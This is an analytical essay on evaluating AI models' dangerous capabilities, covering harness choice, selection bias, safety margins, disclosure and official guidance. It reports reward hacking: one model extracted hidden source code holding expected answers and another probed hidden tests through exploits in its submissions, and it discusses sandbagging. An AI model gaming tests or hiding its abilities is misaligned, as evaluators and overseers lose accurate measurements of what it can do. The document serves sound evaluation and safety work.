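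In practice the excess is often smaller, because harnesses tested on the same tasks share some of their random error. If their errors had a correlation of 0.75, the excess would fall to about 4 points. Also, if one harness is better than the others, part of its lead reflects that difference rather than chance.

Automated searches for better harnesses show the same effect. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports three rounds in which the chosen harness scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323. The same harnesses scored 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when the researchers measured them again. Each round had only two candidates, so choosing from even a short list can noticeably inflate the chosen harness's score.

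Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* by tuning 11 models' prompts and programs for mathematics and law questions. When the winning candidate was scored on the same questions used to choose it, its score was 1.0 to 3.1 points higher on average than a reference that kept selection and scoring separate. Part of this gap arises because the reference averages over the candidates instead of picking one. The gap was large enough to change conclusions about whether tuning had helped.

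The remedy is to choose the harness on one set of tasks and then test it on fresh ones. For its time horizons, METR selects a harness and fixes simple faults on a small development set, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set. Rerunning the chosen harness on the original tasks would not be enough, because it might happen to suit those tasks. Where each task is an entire simulated network, fresh ones may be too expensive. Evaluators should then at least repeat the runs and report how many harnesses they tried.

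An attacker who tries five harnesses on one server can keep any success, so counting a task as solved if any of the five solves it does not inflate the score in this way. But the evaluator should report that the score is for five attempts and five times the budget.

### Successes that come from cheating

A best score is also misleading if the model got it by exploiting a flaw in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. GPT-5.4's results on METR's tasks initially gave it a 50% time horizon of about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, and removing them cut the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. The first figure was about twice the corrected one, so it was not a valid lower bound on what the model could do.

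METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. On others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. The estimate for Sol depends almost entirely on how METR treats these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
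|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement, and it regards all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

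METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for a test of software work. The rule can also understate ability, since a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. On a hacking test, breaking into the grader may even be evidence of the skill the threshold concerns, so the evaluator needs to describe what the model did as well as how the run was scored.

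METR believes that a harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often models cheat. A search for the highest-scoring harness will favour any that makes cheating easier, so evaluators should read the chosen harness's successful runs as carefully as its failed ones.

### When should evaluators stop?

Evaluators could keep looking for a better harness indefinitely because, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges, there will always be some way to improve a model's performance. The paper considers a rule that evaluators should put in more effort than an attacker would, adjusted for quality, but describes this as probably too conservative. It leaves open how much effort is right.

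METR proposed a more practical rule in its 2024 elicitation guidelines. Evaluators sort failures by how easy they would be to fix. A truncated prompt or a refusal is a "spurious" failure, which they should always correct. Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept is a "real" failure, which they should try to reduce on the development tasks but not correct during the test. Some problems, such as a model checking its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens, have a simple fix that would cause trouble elsewhere. Evaluators can correct these during the test or treat them like real failures. Once they have fixed the spurious failures and addressed the five most important causes of failure, they can stop if new types keep appearing.

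This rule makes evaluators look at why runs failed, which a fixed number of hours or dollars would not. The number five is arbitrary, though, and METR described its recommendations as informed guesses that it had not tested in a full evaluation. METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Another team can then try to prove them wrong.

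Evaluators also have to decide when to end a single run. The model's own decision to stop is a poor guide. On a test called AutoLab, *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) compared runs that had stopped with similar runs that continued, and the continuing ones gained roughly 4 to 7 more points. On ExploitBench, however, *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) found that continuing in the same context rarely helped after a burst of signals that the agent was stopping. After such a burst, 96.1% of segments with a DeepSeek model and 99.6% with a MiMo model brought no further gain. One explanation is that the agent is stuck in its current context but could still progress from a fresh one. If so, the harness should respond to a burst of stop signals by starting a new context before the evaluator records a failure.

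Detecting rare successes requires many runs. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 37% chance of failing all of the first 100, and it takes 299 attempts to bring the chance of seeing no success below 5%. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software that stops testing when the estimated success rate is precise enough, but waits longer if the estimate is below 1%. This exception is sensible for dangerous capabilities, where one success in a hundred could matter. More runs can't help if the harness makes success impossible.

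### How large should the safety margin be?

The best result so far may not be the best possible, so evaluators can add a safety margin before comparing it with a threshold. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends conservative margins for this reason. Choosing the size of that margin is the hard part. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for its explanation of how its assessments account for later enhancements, partly because the developer referred to a "safety buffer" without explaining how it had ensured the buffer was wide enough.

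METR tried to measure the necessary margin in 2024, using GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. OpenAI's further training of the base model raised the success rate from 5% to about 30%. METR then added better prompts and tools, and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These raised the rate by another 8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that large gains are hard to find once a developer has trained a model well for agentic work.

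That study seems to have no direct follow-up with newer models, but harness comparisons give a rough idea. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. They also cite independent tests on SWE-bench Verified in which changing the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* instead compares the gains from elicitation to those from 5 to 20 times as much training compute.

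An allowance of 10 to 15 points therefore seems reasonable for an evaluator who has tried only one ordinary harness, although some gaps on other tests have been much larger. An evaluator who has already searched widely should need less. To find out how much less, someone would have to retest thoroughly tested weights a year or two later in the best harness then available. METR's guidelines recommend such retrospective checks.

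A margin can change a decision. Suppose a model scores 40% on 100 fresh tasks and the indicative threshold is 50%. The upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 48%, and adding 10 points for future harnesses gives 58%, so the evaluator can't rule out that the model will cross the threshold. With these allowances, the model would have to score 32% or less for the evaluator to rule that out. If the developer had already lowered the threshold to allow for better harnesses, adding the 10 points would count the same risk twice and cause false alarms.

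The size of the margin also depends on the starting score. Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro improved by about 0.38 on the logit scale, which would raise a score of 10% to only 14%. But Naptime's harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 3.8, ten times as much, so a low score doesn't guarantee that the remaining gain is small. The margin needs a separate allowance for the token budget, preferably based on runs at several token limits.

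None of these figures accounts for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides an ability. They come from models that were presumably trying to succeed and did better with more help. If a model is sandbagging, the gap between its score and what it can do could be any size, and we can't estimate it from past gains from better harnesses.

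## Should evaluators report the strongest-harness score, the standard-harness score, or both?

A safety margin helps an evaluator compare a model with a cut-off, but not with another model. If one team spends a month improving its model's harness and another spends a day, the gap between the models' elicitation-maximized scores reflects the teams' effort as well as the models' ability. Harness-standardized scores avoid this problem because every model runs in the same harness or fixed set of harnesses.

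Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually need both scores, because the strongest-harness score is a better guide to whether a model has reached a threshold, while the standard-harness score is better for comparing it with other models. But producing both takes more work, and a developer can choose between them unless the evaluator decides in advance what each is for.

### The case for each score

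Reporting the maximized score makes false reassurance less likely. In their paper on harness disclosure, Zhang and colleagues cite reports that xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-Agent and 72% to 75% in xAI's own harness. If a hacking test produced the same scores and had an indicative threshold of 65%, an evaluator who used only the standard harness would place the model below the threshold, even though xAI could already get it well above.

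OpenAI describes avoidable under-elicitation as "a measurement failure", because a score held down by the harness doesn't measure the capability the evaluator is making a claim about. On this view, a standard harness is just one of the harnesses an attacker could choose, and usually not the best.

Developers also need to know whether a new model is more capable than one they have already evaluated, and how fast a capability is growing. The standard-harness score is better for these comparisons because a constant harness matters more than a strong one, which is why METR keeps a few fixed harnesses for its time horizons. Other teams can also rerun a standard harness to check the result, and evaluators can't raise one model's score by putting extra effort into its harness.

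A single shared harness may suit some models better than others, particularly those trained in it. Zhang and colleagues cite a harness from LangChain, a maker of agent software, that was tuned around one model and scored lower with another. They also warn that keeping the harness fixed excludes real improvements in harness design. For example, a standard harness designed before compaction became common would understate what the newest models can do on long tasks.

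Using several standard harnesses reduces the bias. In the earlier *PolyWorkBench* comparison, where the ranking of Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.1 depended on the harness, an evaluator who had chosen both Codex and Claude Code in advance would report averages of 81% for Opus and 78% for GLM. The evaluator should also publish the separate scores, because the average doesn't show how much Opus's score depends on the harness.

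### Matching the harness to the claim

In OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators, the choice of harness depends on which of three kinds of claim the evaluator wants to support.

| Claim | Harness OpenAI recommends | What the report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a kind of task when well elicited | The strongest credible one, with tools and a budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Why this setup is a credible stand-in for the claimed capability |
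| One system outperforms another | A shared harness, or a fixed set chosen beforehand, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared setup and its known limitations |
| Safeguards withstand attack | One that supports the strongest credible attack by the relevant adversary | The safeguards, the attack strategy and the effort allowed |

Evaluators may compare systems that each use a harness optimized for them, but OpenAI asks them to label the result as a comparison of systems. OpenAI says building a custom harness for every task and system would be ideal for elicitation but impractical.

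This scheme resolves much of the dispute, because supporters of the two scores often defend different claims. A threshold decision usually needs the first kind of claim, but the published evidence may mainly support the second, as it did in OpenAI's automated hacking tests of Astra.

The scheme is less clear about whose resources matter. A "capable user" might be a programmer with a subscription or a state intelligence agency, and reasonable spending differs greatly between them. An evaluator applying the playbook to a threshold should match the resources of the adversary in the threat model, as OpenAI's own safety framework requires, and name that adversary.

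### Whose interests does a Codex baseline serve?

OpenAI also asks outside evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own harness, as a "common floor". It reasons that users are likely to rely on Codex, and that evaluators using a stripped-down interface could miss abilities that users would find. When the scores inform a threshold decision, this request seems to go against OpenAI's commercial interest, because a higher hacking score makes costly restrictions more likely.

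OpenAI may have the opposite interest when its models are compared with competitors' models. It suggests Codex as one open-source harness that could provide the same agent loop and tools for different companies' models. If OpenAI's models have had more training in Codex, using it for the comparison would make them look better than their rivals. On a hacking test, a rival's model could look both less capable and less dangerous than it is. But the advantage isn't certain, given METR's null result for GPT-5 in Codex.

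A more practical risk is that evaluators short of time or money will report only the standard-harness score, which is a floor. That wouldn't meet OpenAI's own standard for capability claims, which requires the strongest credible setup. OpenAI also gives evaluators guidance on maximum elicitation, but an outside team that relies on it may depend on one company for the model, the harness and the advice on how to use them.

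Readers often can't tell how independent the choice of harness was. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 and found that only three gave details about conflicts of interest, contracts, or how organisations and auditors were selected. A sensible compromise would be to keep the Codex baseline, add at least one harness that OpenAI didn't build, and state who chose each.

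### How much do evaluators disclose?

Zhang and colleagues argue that scores on long agent tasks aren't valid for comparing models unless evaluators disclose the harness. They accept either a locked design, in which every model runs in one specified harness, or a crossed design, in which evaluators report how much the model and the harness each contribute. The smallest crossed design has two models and two harnesses, with the same tasks, grader and stopping rules throughout.

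They also propose a "Harness Card" with seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. In the earlier example with scores of 38% and 61%, the two cards would differ under tools (clear error messages), context (compaction) and scheduling (the prompt to continue). A reader could then see what might explain the gap, though not how much each feature contributed.

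Current practice is far from this. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that tested language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. It obtained machine-readable full text for 4,766 of them and used a language model to extract the test settings. About 72% of the papers described the prompting strategy, but only 5.6% of those testing models that could use tools disclosed whether the model had been given any.

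Gringras and Salahshoor could work out every applicable setting for 3,052 papers, and 36 of those papers (1.2%) disclosed all the settings. The rate rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026, and was 2.4% for papers on coding. These are academic papers, half of them in medicine, so the figures don't measure how well developers report dangerous-capability tests. The audit also can't show whether the missing details would have changed any paper's conclusion.

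Agent benchmark papers have more to disclose than classical ones and seem to disclose it less fully. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a small pilot audit, gave agent benchmarks a mean disclosure score of 0.38, compared with 0.66 for classical ones, partly because only the agent papers had a harness to describe. Every zero was for an omission rather than a false statement, so the audit suggests that harness software should produce the disclosures automatically. This would take little extra work because the software already holds the prompts, tool list and limits for each run.

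### What official bodies recommend

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the most direct official advice on standardizing. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises evaluators to always score different models' outputs in the same way, but to standardize prompts and settings more or less strictly depending on their goal. Testing a model with a prompt that works badly for it reveals little about what the model could do with a better prompt.

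The network asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. It also recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the experiments and a draft report before work on the model begins. The guidance formally excludes agent tests, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. It refers readers to other documents on harness design, including a draft from the US standards agency.

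NIST's draft, released for comment in January 2026, covers automated tests of language models and agents and includes a section on analysing and reporting results. A companion NIST document recommends explicit statistical models. NIST researchers tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks to separate sources of variation and estimate how hard each question was. Evaluators could apply the same approach to harnesses if they tested enough of them.

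NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an agent system as typically a model together with "scaffolding software that equips it with tools". This supports treating the harness as part of what evaluators test, though the document is about handling incidents rather than reporting scores.

The centre's newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 22. "SI" stands for super intelligence. Many biological thresholds concern uplift, which is the improvement in what people can do with a model's help.

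These US documents are voluntary. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had completed its framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which is also voluntary. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter for developers who sign it. According to the International Network, it requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility. A custom attack harness may be closer to real conditions, while a public standard harness is easier for others to reproduce, so a developer has a reason to use both.

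### The costs of reporting both

Most of the extra money goes on searching for a stronger harness. Keeping the tuning tasks separate also leaves fewer tasks for the final score. The International Network suggests, as a starting point, using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final score. On a test of 100 hacking tasks, that might leave 25 for the final score. A score near 50% would then have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, twice as large as with all 100 tasks.

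The network acknowledges that the number of tasks matters more than these percentages. Evaluators with few realistic hacking tasks could tune the harness on older, cheaper exercises and keep the realistic ones for the final measurement. They would then have to check that the harness also handles long runs.

Evaluators can also save money on comparing models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates that spreading the same number of tasks across nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from 0.44 to 0.75. Better allocation could cut the cost of such rankings by up to 83%. The savings could help fund tests of a particular danger, but those tests wouldn't become cheaper themselves, because customer service tasks can't replace hacking tasks.

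Evaluators should also test with the standard harness first. If a model clearly exceeds the threshold there, the developer has reason to look more closely without waiting for a stronger harness. If the model falls below the threshold, the evaluator should start searching for a stronger harness. This order also limits delay, because the developer can apply temporary controls while the search continues, as OpenAI did with Astra.

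Publishing the strongest harness could be dangerous. A harness that makes a model better at hacking would also help a criminal who downloaded it, and even a precise description might reveal which feature improved the model's performance. OpenAI therefore makes its list of recommended disclosures subject to security and confidentiality concerns. Evaluators could publish the standard harness in full and give the strongest harness's code to a government institute that can rerun it. They would still publicly report the strongest harness's score, its cost and the skill needed to build something similar.

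The hardest problem is that developers can cite whichever score suits them. A company could advertise a coding model with its maximized score and cite the standardized one when discussing danger. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not stop developers from selecting harnesses strategically. Preregistration helps if it includes the decision rule. For example, an evaluator could commit to comparing the maximized score with the threshold and using the standardized score only to compare models. The developer could still cite the wrong score, but readers could see that it had done so.

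### Four possible outcomes

Suppose again that a developer has set a 50% threshold on a test of 100 hacking tasks. The original scores of 38% and 61% form one of four possible patterns. The strongest-harness scores in the table come from fresh tasks.

| Outcome | Standard harness | Strongest harness | What the scores support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both above | 62% | 78% | A closer look at once |
| Only the strongest above | 38% | 61% | A closer look, and a check on where the line came from |
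| Both below, still rising | 27% | 44%, up from 37% with a tenth of the tokens | Only a claim about the budgets tested |
| Both below, flat | 26% | 31%, the same as with a tenth of the tokens | A dated finding that the model is below the line, if other checks agree |

If both scores are above the threshold, the developer doesn't have to decide which harness counts, because the model passes the threshold even with the standard one. A higher strongest-harness score might still affect how strong the safeguards should be. But both harnesses are tested on the same tasks with the same grader, so leaked answers could have raised both scores. New tasks and expert-led attacks would therefore be more useful than a third harness.

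If only the strongest-harness score is above the threshold, the developer should look more closely, because public harnesses already provide features like those of the strongest harness, and most attackers could therefore have them. A score of 61% that depended on a private collection of exploits would be weaker evidence about what ordinary criminals could do.

It is still unclear whether 50% is the right threshold for the fuller harness. Zhang and colleagues' grid of two models and two harnesses can help answer this. Suppose an earlier model scored 30% in the plain harness. If the fuller harness helps both models equally on the logit scale, the earlier model should score about 52% in it, and a model exactly at the 50% threshold in the plain harness should score about 72%.

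The meaning of the 52% depends on how well testers had examined the earlier model. If experts had tested it in a strong harness and found it harmless, then the 50% threshold is too low for the fuller harness, and the new model's 61% may be a false alarm. If earlier testers had used only the plain harness, they may have missed a danger in the old model as well. If the earlier model scores only 33% in the fuller harness instead of 52%, most of the new model's gain is specific to that model, so a general shift between harnesses can't account for the 61%.

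**If both scores are below the threshold but still rising**, it would be wrong to report that the model lacks the ability. Suppose the 44% came from runs with 50 million tokens per task. If each tenfold increase in tokens continues to add 7 points, the model will reach 50% with about 360 million tokens. At $1 per million, that is $360 per task, which a criminal group could easily afford.

This is a reason to run larger tests, but it isn't a reliable prediction. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can reach have stopped changing as its budget grows. It is also developing ways to forecast results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. Until those methods are ready, the evaluator should report 44% as the performance of this harness at this budget.

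**Both scores are below the cut-off and flat.** Of the four patterns, only this one supports a finding that the model is below the cut-off. If the model scores 31% on 100 fresh tasks, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 39%. Adding 10 points to allow for better harnesses gives 49%, just under the cut-off.

A full context window, refusals or a missing tool could also produce a flat curve, so the evaluator still needs to read the failed runs, include a positive control and, if the model might be sandbagging, try fine-tuning.

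If the standard harness scored higher than the one selected as strongest, that would be a warning. The evaluator should include the standard harness when searching for the strongest, so the likely explanations are chance, a fault, or a selected harness that suited the tuning tasks better than the fresh ones.

### What a report should contain

OpenAI recommends reporting the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. It doesn't explicitly ask for results from harnesses that the evaluators rejected, which the International Network's guidance on records would cover. Those results matter because a score of 61% means something different if the three other harnesses scored about the same than if they scored far lower. A report on the example with 38% and 61% might contain the following entries.

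| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | What a small criminal group could do with up to $1,000 per target |
| Harnesses tried | Four, scoring 38%, 47%, 55% and 61%; the evaluators chose the best on 40 other tasks |
| Who chose them | The developer suggested one, and the evaluators built or selected the other three |
| Budget curve | In the best harness, 49% with 2 million tokens per task and 61% with 20 million; still rising |
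| Attempts and cost | One submission per run, five runs per task, $20 per run, about $33 per success |
| Validity checks | Reviewers read every successful run and rejected two that found the hidden string without breaking in; the model refused no tasks |
| Positive control | The same procedure found the skill in 9 of 10 campaigns on a model known to have it |

The budget curve changes the conclusion because the best harness scored below the threshold with 2 million tokens and was still improving with 20 million. The 61% score is therefore a lower bound for a group that could spend more than $20 per run. The spread in scores across harnesses also roughly indicates how much the score might change in an untested harness, although four hand-picked harnesses are too few to estimate absolute reliability well.

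### Writing a threshold that evaluators can test

Much of the argument over which score counts could be settled earlier, when the developer writes the threshold. "The model can break into well-defended networks" leaves the actor, the budget and the harness open. A more precise version might be:

*A model reaches this threshold if a group of up to five experienced criminals could use it to break into at least half of a set of well-defended company networks, starting without inside access, spending at most $1,000 per network, and using any harness that is public or that they could build within a month.*

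The limits on the group's skill and its month of work determine which harnesses the evaluator should try, and the $1,000 limit determines where the budget curve should end. The requirement about inside access would have shown that the setup error in UK AISI's Zero Energy test mattered.

A developer could abuse this precision by specifying a weak attacker. Setting separate thresholds for different actors would make that harder, particularly if one covers a well-funded group that has stolen the weights. Precise rules can also become outdated, which is partly why Anthropic gave up fixed figures for elicitation. The policy could therefore specify the actor and its budget, while a technical annex lists the current harnesses and token limits.

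Money is a better unit than tokens for the policy because, as AISI points out, falling prices make large token budgets affordable to more people. In the rising example above, the projected crossing point was 360 million tokens. An attacker with $100 per task couldn't afford that at $1 per million tokens but could at about 28 cents. The developer could commit in advance to running a new test if the price falls to that level.

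Other such events might include the release or theft of the weights, new tools or permissions for the model, the discovery of a fault in the grader, or the passage of six months. Evaluation reports rarely state what would make their findings obsolete, according to *Audit Cards*, so readers may keep relying on a result after the conditions behind it have changed.

The most useful trigger for retesting may be the appearance of a better public harness, but someone has to notice it. To do this, a developer could keep 100 private tasks and run the model on each one five times in every major new harness. Suppose *p* is the model's chance of solving a given task in one run, and *p*(1 − *p*) averages 0.1 across tasks in both the old and new harnesses. Random variation between runs then gives the difference between the two scores a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If a gain of 5 points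 required full retesting, chance alone would seldom trigger it in any one comparison, and the rule would detect most gains of 10 points or more on those tasks.
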